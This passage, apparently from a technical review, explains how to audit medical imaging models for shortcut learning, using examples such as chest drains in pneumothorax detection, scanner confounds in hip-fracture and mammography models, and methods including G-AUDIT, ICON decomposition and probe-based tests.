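The networks learned more than drains, since they scored well above 0.50 on the sets without drains. But they recognised pneumothorax better when a drain was present, and training on six times as many images reduced the difference on CheXpert only from 0.104 to 0.080.

Moving to NIH-CXR14 lowered the networks' score on the evenly mixed set by 0.066, an unremarkable drop for a new hospital. The drop was 0.036 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.112 for those without. What the networks had learned about drains seems to have transferred better than what they had learned about collapsed lungs.

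None of these sets contained healthy lungs with drains, so the experiment could not test whether a drain causes false alarms. The three sets differed only in their pneumothorax images, and part of the gap could exist because collapses without drains are harder to see. Collapse sizes were similar in the data of Rueckel and colleagues, which makes that explanation less likely, but those images came from a different hospital.

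### Hip fractures matched step by step

An X-ray carries many traces of the hospital where it was taken, and balancing a test set for one of them may leave the diagnosis correlated with the others. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) removed such correlations in stages. They used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture.

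In one study, image models predicted the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, the scanner's manufacturer with 0.98 and the presence of a fracture with 0.78. A model trained on administrative details alone, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. Doctors handle patients differently when they suspect a fracture, and the administrative records show those differences.

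The test set contained 207 X-rays with a fracture. For each one, the researchers selected the most similar X-ray without a fracture, never using the same one twice. They calculated similarity from a list of recorded variables and made the list longer at each stage.

| How the images without fractures were chosen | AUC |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| At random, about one per fracture | 0.77 |
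| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on all of these and on the hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than chance. An auditor who balanced the test set only for age and sex, the attributes public collections most often include, would have found almost nothing wrong.

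When the researchers matched patients on symptoms, they also happened to equalise the odds of a fracture across the two most-used scanners, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 could reflect symptoms, scanners or both.

This model was also unusually likely to learn which scanner took each X-ray. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, and reduced the network's representation of it to the ten numbers that captured the most variation between images. The scanner was the best single predictor of eight of those ten. A thin fracture line was unlikely to survive this processing, so the experiment is stronger evidence that matching can reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts than that commercial fracture detectors rely on them.

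The team repeated the matching with a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and the AUC was 0.99 with both randomly chosen and fully matched controls. That model first finds the hip joint and then examines it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and its training images had better labels. The team had fewer variables to match on in Adelaide, so the test was less demanding. Still, the result resembles that of the shortcut-free model in the table, and it is evidence that matching does not by itself make the task impossible.

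### Mammography and the AUC paradox

Pooling images from several sources can create a correlation that is absent from each source alone. Zech and colleagues encountered this with pneumonia data from two hospitals, and the early COVID-19 collections were the extreme case. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) combined exams from Washington University in St. Louis with exams from OPTIMAM, a British collection with a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening would find. In the test set, cancer was present in 0.9% of the American screening exams and 31.4% of the British ones.

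They erased everything outside the breast from the images, then trained three versions of the same network. For the first, they did not balance the data from the two countries. For the second, they drew cancers and non-cancers equally from the two countries. For the third, they also excluded diagnostic exams, which are more common among women with symptoms or suspicious findings.

| Model | American exams | British exams | Both together |
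|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Countries balanced in training | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| Countries balanced, screening exams only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

The original model's AUC on the combined set is higher than its AUC in either country. Tsue and colleagues call this the AUC paradox. Someone choosing between the three models in the table by their combined AUC would rank them in exactly the wrong order.

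The pooled set had 692 cancers, 590 of them British, and 12,781 exams without cancer, 11,491 of them American. The AUC is based on pairs of one exam with cancer and one without, and in 77% of these pairs the cancer is British and the other exam is American. Labeling every British exam as cancer and every American exam as cancer-free would therefore give an AUC of 0.876 without using the images.

To measure how much the network gained in this way, the researchers compared two extreme subsets. One combined British cancers with American exams without cancer, and the other reversed the countries. The original model's AUC was 0.367 lower on the reversed subset, and the published figures imply about 0.98 on the first and 0.61 on the second. After the researchers balanced the countries in training, the difference shrank to 0.092.

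A second paradox appeared within the American data. Cancer was about ten times as common in diagnostic exams as in screening exams. The country-balanced model had an AUC of 0.903 on both types of exam together, but only 0.862 and 0.861 on the two types separately. The British data showed no such effect, perhaps because they included only 243 diagnostic exams.

Scanner type produced no paradox, but this did not rule out a shortcut. The American exams came mainly from two Hologic machines, and the third model's AUC was 0.925 on the older one, 0.860 on the newer one and 0.882 overall. The model generally gave higher scores to exams from the newer machine, where cancer was more common. Its AUC was 0.083 lower on an American subset that reversed this correlation than on one that followed it, and the difference was 0.102 in the British data. The American comparison is uncertain because only 14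 of the cancers came from the older scanner.

A model can use even the lettering on a mammogram to predict cancer. The team trained a network on mammograms with all breast tissue removed, leaving only the markers that give the side and view. It still predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.691 in the American data, where images without a marker were about twice as likely to show cancer as those with one.

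Pooling test cases from different collections can raise or lower a model's AUC. Tsue and colleagues simulated two collections in which a model had an AUC of 0.7 on each. When 20% of cases in the first and 80% in the second were positive, and the model scored everything in the second much higher, the pooled AUC rose to 0.85. If disease is equally common in both, the same kind of offset pulls the pooled AUC below 0.7, because many healthy cases from one collection now score higher than diseased cases from the other. Balancing a test set exposes a shortcut in the same way, because the shortcut then lowers the model's performance instead of raising it.

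Reporting each source separately removes the inflation but does not reveal the offset. A model can rank patients well at two sites and still score everyone at one of them too high. A single threshold for both sites would then cause too many false alarms at one or too many missed cancers at the other. The auditor should also compare average scores between the sites, separately for patients with and without cancer.

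### Original, balanced and reversed sets compared

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, built shortcuts into their training data deliberately and tested every network on three kinds of set. They were comparing ways to prevent shortcut learning, but their results also show how well each kind of test set detects it. The three tasks were:

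- Fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, with the patient's sex as the shortcut.
- Drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial filter as the shortcut. The filter removes a narrow band of fine detail, to imitate noise from a scanner.
- Handwritten digits, sorted into 0–4 and 5–9, with the thickness of the line as the shortcut.

In the training images, the shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. In the reversed test sets it disagreed with the label 95% of the time, and in the balanced test sets the shortcut and label were unrelated. The original test sets were the collections' own test images. The table compares ordinary training with rebalanced training, in which the researchers repeated images with rare combinations of shortcut and label to weaken the correlation.

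| Task | Training | Original set | Balanced set | Reversed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid and sex | Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Fluid and sex | Rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Drusen and filter | Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Drusen and filter | Rebalanced | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Digits and thickness | Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Digits and thickness | Rebalanced | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

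For the chest X-rays, the balanced set gave the same result as the original, probably because sex and fluid are only weakly linked in CheXpert's own test images, so the original was already nearly balanced. A score of 0.79 on either set suggests a mediocre network that doesn't use a shortcut. Only comparison with the rebalanced network, which scored 0.88, shows that ordinary training lowered performance, and the auditor of a commercial product rarely has a second version to compare. On the reversed set, the ordinary network's score fell by 0.33 to 0.46, which is hard to explain without the shortcut. The size of the fall matters here, because 0.46 is within the normal variation around 0.50.

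The ordinary test failed in a different way on the eye scans. None of the original test images had been through the filter, so the test could not reveal the shortcut, and the network scored 0.99. On the reversed set, the average score fell to 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across five networks built the same way but trained on different splits of the data. These networks evidently relied on the filter to very different degrees, so an audit of one version of a product may not apply to the next.

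The strength of the correlation in training also mattered. With the digits, countermeasures did not substantially improve performance on the reversed set when the correlation was 85% or weaker. They improved it by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points at 95%, and the best methods improved it by 25 to 30 points at 98%. An auditor may therefore find no sign that a model relies on a concept that was only loosely correlated with the disease in training, and that finding can be correct.

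Rebalancing made the networks rely less on the concept but did not erase it. In the digit networks, a simple classifier could predict line thickness from the part of the representation used for the digits. Its accuracy was 80% after ordinary training and 84% after rebalancing. A linear probe or similar test would have shown no improvement, but the reversed set showed a clear one.

### Screening a dataset before testing any model

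Counting combinations is easy for one suspected shortcut, but with dozens of recorded attributes, an auditor has to decide which ones to balance first. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to rank them using only the dataset. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to medical records and tables as G-AUDIT. Johns Hopkins University developed G-AUDIT with researchers at the FDA. The journal *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the work, according to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*.

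The method assumes that an attribute can become a shortcut only if it helps predict the diagnosis and leaves a trace in the image. It measures these two properties separately.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the diagnosis *Y*:

utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the diagnosis, −Σ p log₂ p over its possible values, which measures its uncertainty in bits. H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. With equal numbers of collapsed and healthy lungs, H(Y) is 1 bit. At the first hospital in the drain example, knowing whether there is a drain leaves 0.52 bits of uncertainty, so the utility of drains is 0.48. Their utility is 0.39 at the second hospital and 0 in the balanced set.

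In the reversed set the utility is 0.48 again, because a drain is just as informative when the correlation is reversed. High utility therefore shows that there is a correlation but not its direction, which the auditor has to read from the counts. The published values are also normalised so that attributes with many categories don't look more useful than they are.

Detectability measures how well a network can recognise the attribute in the image. For skin images, the G-AUDIT procedure is:

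1. Separate the malignant images from the benign ones.
2. Within each group, divide the images into several parts. Train a network on all parts but one to predict the attribute, then record its predictions *Â* for the part left out. Repeat until every image has a prediction.
3. Combine the predictions and calculate detectability = MI(A; Â), the information that they give about the true attribute.

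The first step prevents the network from guessing the attribute from the disease. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated the problem by randomly tagging images with an imaginary attribute, which malignant images were more likely to receive, without altering the images themselves. Networks predicted the tags better than chance because they could recognise malignancy. *Data AUDIT* dealt with this by calculating the mutual information between the predicted and actual attribute, conditional on the diagnosis, CMI(Â; A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A, Y). Every confidence interval for the imaginary attribute then included zero.

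Separating the groups makes sense if the disease affects how the image looks, as it does in most imaging. When the data determine the label instead, Drenkow and colleagues skip this step because it could create a spurious association.

Pavlak and colleagues checked that the measures detect real shortcuts by adding artefacts to skin images in 36 combinations of artefact and correlation strength. The method recognised 32 as visible. The four it missed used very light image compression, which changed the AUC of the skin models by less than 0.001 on average. Among artefacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses.

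### Worst-case losses and the ISIC 2019 results

Utility and detectability have no natural danger level, so Drenkow and colleagues added a calibration that converts utility into a possible loss of AUC:

1. Choose an artificial mark that no network could overlook, such as a watermark in a fixed position, and add it to every malignant image and no benign one. Its utility is then at the maximum.
2. Lower the utility by switching the mark on or off in a randomly chosen share of the images. Make several versions of the dataset in this way.
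3. Train a diagnostic network on each version.
4. Test each network twice, first on images where the mark follows the same pattern as in training, then on images where every benign case has the mark and no malignant one does.
5. Plot the difference between the two AUCs against the utility of the mark. For any real attribute, read off the loss at its measured utility.

They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the diagnosis.

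| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, image height and image width rank highest on both measures, and the calibration gives a worst-case loss of about 0.2 for each. The researchers had resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so a model could not use the original dimensions directly. The dimensions probably stand for the camera or the clinic, whose traces remain in the pixels after resizing. *Data AUDIT* had also ranked image source first for HAM10000, another skin collection, ahead of skin colour, rulers and the violet ink that doctors use to mark the skin.

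The figure of 0.2 is an approximate upper limit, because it assumes that the real attribute is as conspicuous as a watermark and that the correlation reverses completely, which is unlikely in any clinic. But the calibration covers only one attribute at a time. A network that combined several weak clues about which clinic an image came from could lose more than the figure for any single clue suggests, although year, height and width may well be three versions of the same clue.

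An outside auditor can run G-AUDIT on a candidate test set without access to the product. If an attribute has high utility and high detectability in that set, its correlation with the label could hide a shortcut, and the auditor can balance the set on that attribute or reverse the correlation. The auditor still needs the product's outputs to determine whether it relies on the attribute.

The method also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate sign. Age has some utility in the skin data because skin cancer is more common in older people. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether a model should use age.

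The method can rank only attributes that someone has recorded, which is its greatest weakness. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would have found the chest-drain problem automatically, but public chest X-ray collections come without drain labels, and the method could not have identified drains from age, sex and scanner. Rulers and ink are missing from the ISIC table for the same reason. *Data AUDIT* could rank them in HAM10000 only because other researchers had already labelled them. Incomplete records also cause problems. The ISIC analysis left out every image with a missing value, so if one clinic often fails to record skin colour, the audit loses many of that clinic's images.

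### The objection that balanced sets are unrealistic

No hospital has as many healthy lungs with drains as without, so a developer could object that a balanced or reversed set tests the product on a mix of patients it will never encounter. That objection would be justified if the auditor presented the result as an estimate of clinical performance. The drain detector's AUC of 0.50 is not an estimate of its performance at any hospital, and at the first hospital in the example its AUC is 0.875.

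A balanced test set tests whether a model relies on chest drains to identify collapsed lungs. It can do this only because it contains an unrealistically high share of the rare cases on which a drain detector and a collapse detector would disagree. Measuring clinical performance requires a representative set, and the two results belong side by side in an audit report.

Relying on a correlation can make a model less useful to a doctor even where the correlation holds. Badgeley and colleagues write that a product that works entirely on its own can benefit from clues about the patient and the hospital. Most products advise a doctor, though, and the doctor already knows the patient's age and whether there was a fall. In a simulation, the team combined the fracture model's output with such patient data as if the two were independent, as a doctor who trusted the model might. Even at the hospital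 where the correlations hold, the AUC was 0.84, slightly lower than the 0.86 for a model that learned from the images and patient data together.

The drain detector has a worse problem there, since it misses all of the 20% of collapsed lungs that have no drain.

Selecting images to remove one correlation can introduce another. Homeyer and colleagues allow a test subset to be skewed on purpose for one feature, as long as it isn't unexpectedly skewed for others. If nearly all the healthy lungs with drains come from one surgical ward with its own portable scanner, making drains equally common in healthy and collapsed lungs introduces a new correlation with that scanner. The auditor should compare age, scanner, patient position and hospital across all four combinations of drain and collapse, and match the images on whatever differs.

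Matching can't remove every difference, so a lower score on the balanced set might mean only that collapses without drains are harder to see. The model's errors help distinguish this from reliance on drains. If those collapses are just harder to see, the model will miss more of them but won't raise more false alarms on healthy lungs with drains. A model that relies on drains should make both errors more often, provided a radiologist has confirmed that the lungs labelled healthy have fully re-expanded.

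## How correlations in an audit set cause false alarms

Correlations in an audit set can hide a shortcut, and they can also make an auditor report one that doesn't exist. If most patients with a collapsed lung in the audit set also have a chest drain, anything that predicts a collapsed lung also predicts a drain. A linear probe or concept activation vector (CAV) may then seem to show that a model has learned about drains when it has learned only about collapsed lungs.

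### A false alarm in numbers

Suppose a model's last representation is a single number *h*, which is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 for a healthy one, whether or not there is a drain. An auditor tests the model on 200 X-rays with the same drain rates as the first hospital in the earlier example, 80% for collapsed lungs and 5% for healthy ones.

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (h = 1) | 80 | 20 |
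| Healthy lung (h = 0) | 5 | 95 |

The most accurate probe predicts a drain whenever *h* is 1. It is right for 80 + 95 = 175 of the 200 images, or 87.5%. *h* is 1 in 94% of the 85 images with drains and 0 in 83% of the 115 without, so the probe's AUC is 0.88. In a balanced set, the same probe would have an AUC of 0.50.

A CAV leads to the same mistake. A simple way to calculate one is to subtract the average representation of images without drains from that of images with drains, which gives 0.94 − 0.17 = 0.77. If the model's logit is 4h − 2, the gradient is 4 for every image. The sensitivity to "drain" is then 4 × 0.77, which is positive for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. The logit does rise in this direction, but the direction represents collapse rather than drains.

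An auditor can estimate this effect in advance by calculating how well the diagnosis alone predicts the concept. In the CheXpert test images that Glocker and colleagues used, 33% of images of Black patients and 41% of images of other patients showed fluid around the lungs. Using only the presence or absence of fluid to identify Black patients would give an AUC of 0.54, far below the probe's 0.78, so this correlation explains little of that result. The calculation gives a minimum, because a representation may also contain information about the severity of the disease or about other conditions.

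A model can give a high probe score for a concept it had no opportunity to learn. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* describes three breast density models adapted to predict race. Their AUCs were 0.79 to 0.83, with no substantial difference between models trained on racially varied data and those that were not. A network trained from the start to predict race reached 0.95. However, the adaptation changed the density models' weights, so some of the information about race may have entered then.

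### Why a clear drain signal does not solve the problem

If a model does encode chest drains, a probe for them could in principle use only that information and not the collapsed lung. But Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can still use the disease information, even when the concept's own signal is enough for perfect accuracy.

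Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the dividing line and the nearest example. Under mild conditions, ordinary logistic regression approaches the same solution if training continues for long enough. Consider four images with a drain signal and a collapse signal:

| Image | Drain signal | Collapse signal |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy lung, no drain | −1 | −1 |
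| Healthy lung, drain | 3 | −1 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | −3 | 1 |

The drain signal alone separates the images perfectly, with a margin of 1. The probe gives the collapse signal equal weight because doing so increases the margin to 1.41, although it doesn't improve accuracy.

Correlations in an audit set also undermine audits that remove a concept from a representation and treat any drop in performance as evidence that the model relied on it. Kumar and colleagues tested this approach on text classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because every training example had the same value of it. They repeatedly fitted a probe for the concept and removed the direction the probe found. In an artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing, at every level of correlation they tried, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. An auditor would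 have wrongly concluded that the classifiers relied on the concept.

When Kim, Kim and colleagues subtracted patient attributes from chest X-ray representations, part of the drop in AUC may likewise have come from losing information about the finding itself.

A CAV can also represent another concept besides the one on its label. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such CAVs entangled, and their TCAV scores include the effects of both concepts. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that, in everyday photographs, CAVs for buildings apparently responded to sky, and CAVs for cars to roads and buildings.

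### ICON decomposition

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, attribute these false alarms to testing each concept separately. Their method, Independent Canonical Concepts (ICON), considers all the labelled concepts and the diagnosis together. It estimates how much of the variation in a representation each of them accounts for:

1. Put the labels in a matrix C′, with one row per image, one column per concept and a last column for the outcome, such as the diagnosis. Put the representations in a second matrix H, also with one row per image. Rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
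2. Use partial least squares to find a list of weights *u* for the columns of H and another, *v*, for the columns of C′. Both lists have length 1, and the software chooses them so that the weighted sums h̃ = Hu and c̃ = C′v have the largest possible covariance. The blend of concepts c̃ is one "ICON".
3. Subtract from H everything that h̃ predicts, and from C′ everything that c̃ predicts. Repeat step 2 on the remainders to find the next pair, and stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the matrices.
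4. Calculate each pair's share of the representation's variance as ‖γ‖² × Var(h̃) × R² / Var(H). Here γ lists how strongly h̃ predicts each column of H, and R² is the share of the variance of h̃ that the original labels explain in a linear regression.
5. Divide each pair's share among the original columns of C′. Rank the columns by their squared weights in *v*, then add them one at a time to a regression that predicts h̃, starting with the largest. Each column gets credit only for the variance it explains beyond the columns before it. Statisticians call these amounts sequential, or Type I, sums of squares.
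6. Add up each column's credit over all pairs. The variance that remains is the unexplained share, and all the shares together add up to 1.

### Dividing shared variance

The fifth step determines whether a correlated concept causes a false alarm. In the 200 X-rays, drains and collapse have a correlation of 0.76, so drains alone predict 0.76², or 58%, of the variance in *h*. Collapse predicts all of it. Common rules divide this variance very differently:

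| Rule | Drain | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable on its own (marginal R²) | 58% | 100% |
| Only what a variable adds to all the others (partial R²) | 0% | 42% |
| Average over every possible order (Shapley R²) | 29% | 71% |
| Largest weight first (ICON) | 0% | 100% |

The data do not determine which variable should be credited with the shared variance, the 58% that both can predict. ICON assigns all of it to the variable with the larger weight, here the collapse. This rule is a convention that Rane and colleagues chose because it reduces false positives in screening.

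The same convention can hide a real shortcut. Suppose another model's logit on these X-rays is 3d + 2c plus a constant, where *d* stands for a collapsed lung and *c* for a drain. ICON, applied to the logit, attributes 92% of the variance to collapse and 8% to drains. Yet adding a drain raises the logit by 2, enough to move a score from 0.50 to 0.88. A modest change in the model, to a logit of 2d + 3c as in the mixed model, swaps the shares, giving drains 92% and collapse 8%.

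In a balanced set with drains in half the images, no variance is shared and the order doesn't matter. The share attributed to drains is then 31% for one model and 69% for the other.

### A simulation with known answers

Rane and colleagues tested ICON against known answers using ToyBrains, their program for generating small pictures of coloured shapes. They created 100 concepts, of which 15 affected the pictures. Two of these also affected the outcome, so a network could use them as shortcuts. The other 85 did not affect the pictures, but 60 of them were correlated with a concept that did.

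The team trained 90 networks and calculated each concept's true importance from how much the representations varied when the concept changed. They then compared ICON with seven other methods, giving each the same 500 pictures and 30 concepts. An error of 0 means a method divided importance among the concepts correctly, and 1 means its division disagreed completely with the true one.

In the two layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. The linear probe gave concepts with no real effect 8 to 12 times higher importance at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0, while ICON's estimate barely changed. ICON's error leveled off at about 250 pictures, whereas partial R² needed about 5,000 to do as well in the layer before the output.

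At the output, partial R² had a slightly lower error (0.14 against 0.15). An auditor who can obtain only a product's scores may therefore do just as well with an ordinary regression of the logits on the concepts and the diagnosis.

The comparison favours ICON in two ways. First, probe and CAV scores don't measure shares of variance, so part of their error comes from the difference in scale, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. Second, the simulation generated the 15 concepts that affect the pictures so that they were independent of one another. When two listed concepts were correlated, at most one of them had a real effect, which suits a rule that gives all the shared variance to one variable. The harder case, in which two correlated concepts both influence the model, arose only when one was a shortcut and the other was the outcome.

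### Skin models with an inserted microscope artefact

The team's next experiment used the ISIC 2019 skin images. They removed the 795 images that already showed the edge of a microscope lens, then trained ten networks with an artificial lens edge inserted into 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of the melanomas. The artefact raised balanced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points in the 10% network and by 7.0 points in the 90% network.

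When the researchers audited all ten networks on the same set, with the artefact in 10% of the melanomas, the artefact's ICON score at the output rose from about 0% for the clean network to 43% for the network most exposed to it. The ICON scores in this experiment are shares of the total importance given to nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, excluding unexplained variance.

To test for false alarms, the researchers kept the clean network unchanged and audited it with nine sets, in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the artefact stayed below 1% in the last two layers with all nine sets. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation, up to 12%, and the scores of two CAV methods fluctuated but stayed high.

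They also tested for confusion between two artefacts. Using the network trained with the microscope artefact in 40% of melanomas, they added timestamps, which were not in its training data, to some of the audit images that showed the microscope artefact. As the correlation between the two artefacts rose from 0.32 to 0.95, ICON's score for the timestamp stayed below 1%. One CAV method scored it at about 9%, and the other's score varied between 0.5% and 11%.

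Rane and colleagues assume that an artefact should score zero if the network has never encountered it. This is reasonable for testing what the network learned in training, but an unfamiliar object can still change a network's output. Comparing the network's output on each image with and without the artefact would show whether it did.

Differences between layers helped explain the result. The early layers of both the clean network and the 40% network encoded the microscope artefact, because it was visible in the images. It largely disappeared before the output of the clean network but remained in the 40% network. An auditor who tested only an early layer could have raised a false alarm about the clean network with any method, including ICON.

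### Binge drinking and sex

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to brain MRI models from UK Biobank, a large British health study, where nobody knew the right answer. One network distinguished weekly or daily binge drinkers from people who reported never binge drinking with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the network's output to sex and almost no additional variance to binge drinking. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to binge drinking, body-mass index and past addiction as well. It was therefore unclear whether the network had found a real sign of heavy drinking.

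The researchers trained the same kind of network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, and its accuracy was 53.3%. In the original sample, the correlation between sex and binge drinking was 0.23. With roughly equal numbers in each group, guessing from sex alone would be right about (1 + 0.23) / 2, or 61.5%, of the time, and the original network did no better.

Retraining shows what a network can learn without the shortcut, so it is only indirect evidence about the original network. The accuracy of 53.3% also does not rule out a weak sign of drinking in the scans. Even so, the result agrees with ICON's. A second network design gave a similar result, with 46% of the output variance attributed to sex, so the shortcut probably comes from the data.

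### Brain age

The other network estimated a person's age from an MRI scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope that the gap between estimated and actual age will reveal diseases that age the brain. The gap would be less useful if the estimates depended on scanner settings or social circumstances.

ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the estimates to age and under 1% to all other concepts combined. The probe's top concept after age was employment status, which is expected because older people are more likely to be retired.

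The team checked the five highest-ranked concepts from each method, eight in all, in two ways. For each concept, they built pairs of test sets with matching ages and removed the concept's correlation with age from one set in each pair. If the network used the concept as a substitute for age, its error should be larger on that set. They also tested whether the network's estimates were still related to the concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts.

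| Concept | ICON | Probe | Change in error (years) | p-value, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.004 | 0.001 | not possible | below 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | +0.010 | below 0.001 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
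| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | not possible | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant. In the second check, only the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age passed the threshold of 0.00625. Blood pressure narrowly missed it, which makes the agreement with ICON's ranking less striking. The check with matched sets was also impossible for employment status, the probe's main candidate, because the youngest age groups included no retired people. The evidence that the network ignores employment therefore comes only from the second check.

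### The unexplained share and other limits

About 22% of the variance in the brain-age estimates remained unexplained. This is essentially the part that age doesn't account for, so it is the part researchers hope to use as a sign of disease. It could contain real biological differences, an unlisted shortcut or random error, and ICON cannot distinguish between these.

A large unexplained share can indicate that the list of concepts is inadequate, which separate probe scores cannot do. It does not identify what is missing, and because ICON is linear, it also includes listed concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly. In the skin networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer the team examined, so ICON's low score for an artefact there applies only to the small part of the representation that the labels could explain.

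ICON is also observational, so a high share doesn't prove that changing the concept would change the output. Rane and colleagues recommend including every available label, comparing several layers and confirming any suspicious concept with a targeted test. The evidence for ICON so far comes from its developers, who chose the experiments and the competing methods.

### Removing the correlation from the set

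The auditor can avoid shared variance by balancing the audit set for drains. Another option is to separate the images by diagnosis first, as G-AUDIT does, then fit and test one probe on collapsed lungs and another on healthy lungs. Kumar and colleagues use the same idea to build a probe free of task information, by training it on examples that share one task label. In the drain example, *h* is 1 for every collapsed lung, so a probe restricted to those images could do no better than chance at detecting drains.

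Both options leave fewer images. Of the 200 X-rays, only 20 collapsed lungs have no drain and only five healthy lungs have one. Balancing each group so that exactly half the lungs have drains would leave 40 collapsed and 10 healthy lungs, a quarter of the original set. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on strength before training a model to predict strength. This discards many of the strongest and weakest people, which reduces statistical power and narrows the range the model covers. Matching images in an audit set would have the same effects. For some concepts, as with employment and age, there may be no suitable people to match.

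The auditor should also check that the balancing worked. If it did, the concept alone should predict the diagnosis no better than chance. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compared ways to correct for sex and recruitment site, and tested how well sex and site each predicted drinking without any brain images.

ICON can use all the images, but its results depend on the convention for shared variance. Running it on both the full set and a balanced subset would reveal cases like the 3d + 2c model, where the share for drains rises from 8% to 31%.

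### Running several detectors

ShortKit-ML, a software toolkit from Cajas and colleagues, runs several detectors on the same representations and counts how many flag a shortcut. The team defines a shortcut as information about a patient attribute that remains in the representation after accounting for the diagnosis. In principle, this excludes the false alarm in the drain example, but the detectors only approximate the definition.

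The researchers tested 12 detectors on artificial representations, in which they shifted some of the numbers for one group of patients. Five detectors reported a shortcut when the shift was 0.2 standard deviations, and eight did when it was 0.8 or more. Three of the detectors always report a shortcut, even in data without a shift. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree produced no false alarms in that data, but it missed every shift of 0.2.

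Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence when they can all make the same mistake. The artificial data without a shortcut contained no information about the attribute. In a real audit set where the attribute is correlated with the disease, several detectors might respond to the disease, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

On MIMIC-CXR, five of 13 detectors reported race as a shortcut for each of four networks. In three of the networks, those five included the three detectors that always report a shortcut, and in the fourth they included two of them. Another detector, based on frequencies, always gave false alarms on artificial representations of 512 numbers, and the real networks' representations are probably at least that large. If all these detectors are excluded, only one detector, based on clustering, supports the finding in three of the four networks.

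Cajas and colleagues' linear probe did not detect race in any network, on either MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert. They suggest that networks encode race in a weaker or nonlinear form that probes miss. But Glocker and colleagues trained linear probes on 76,205 images, and these predicted race on CheXpert with AUCs of about 0.8. Cajas and colleagues used at most 2,000 images per collection and a fixed threshold for detection, which may explain the difference.

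They also repeated the analysis among patients who shared a diagnosis, such as fluid around the lungs. After excluding the three detectors that always report a shortcut, an average of 3.6 of the remaining 10 still reported sex as a shortcut on CheXpert, and 4.0 did on MIMIC-CXR. A correlation between sex and the shared diagnosis cannot explain those results, although differences in severity or in other conditions still could.

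## Audit sets made of altered images

Even in a balanced audit set, images with and without chest drains come from different patients, who may differ in ways nobody recorded. An auditor can avoid this by altering an image, for example by erasing the drain from an X-ray, and running both versions through the model. The patient, the scanner and the collapsed lung are the same in both versions, so only the edit can explain a change in the output.

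A pair like this is stronger evidence that a model relies on the drain than a comparison of two groups is, as long as the edit changes nothing else the model can use. Suppose a model ignores drains but responds to blur, and its logit is 4d + 1.5b − 2, where *d* is 1 for a collapsed lung and *b* is 1 if software has smoothed part of the image. If an editing program leaves a smooth patch wherever it draws a drain, adding a drain to an image of a healthy lung raises the score from 0.12 to 0.38, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model relies on drains.

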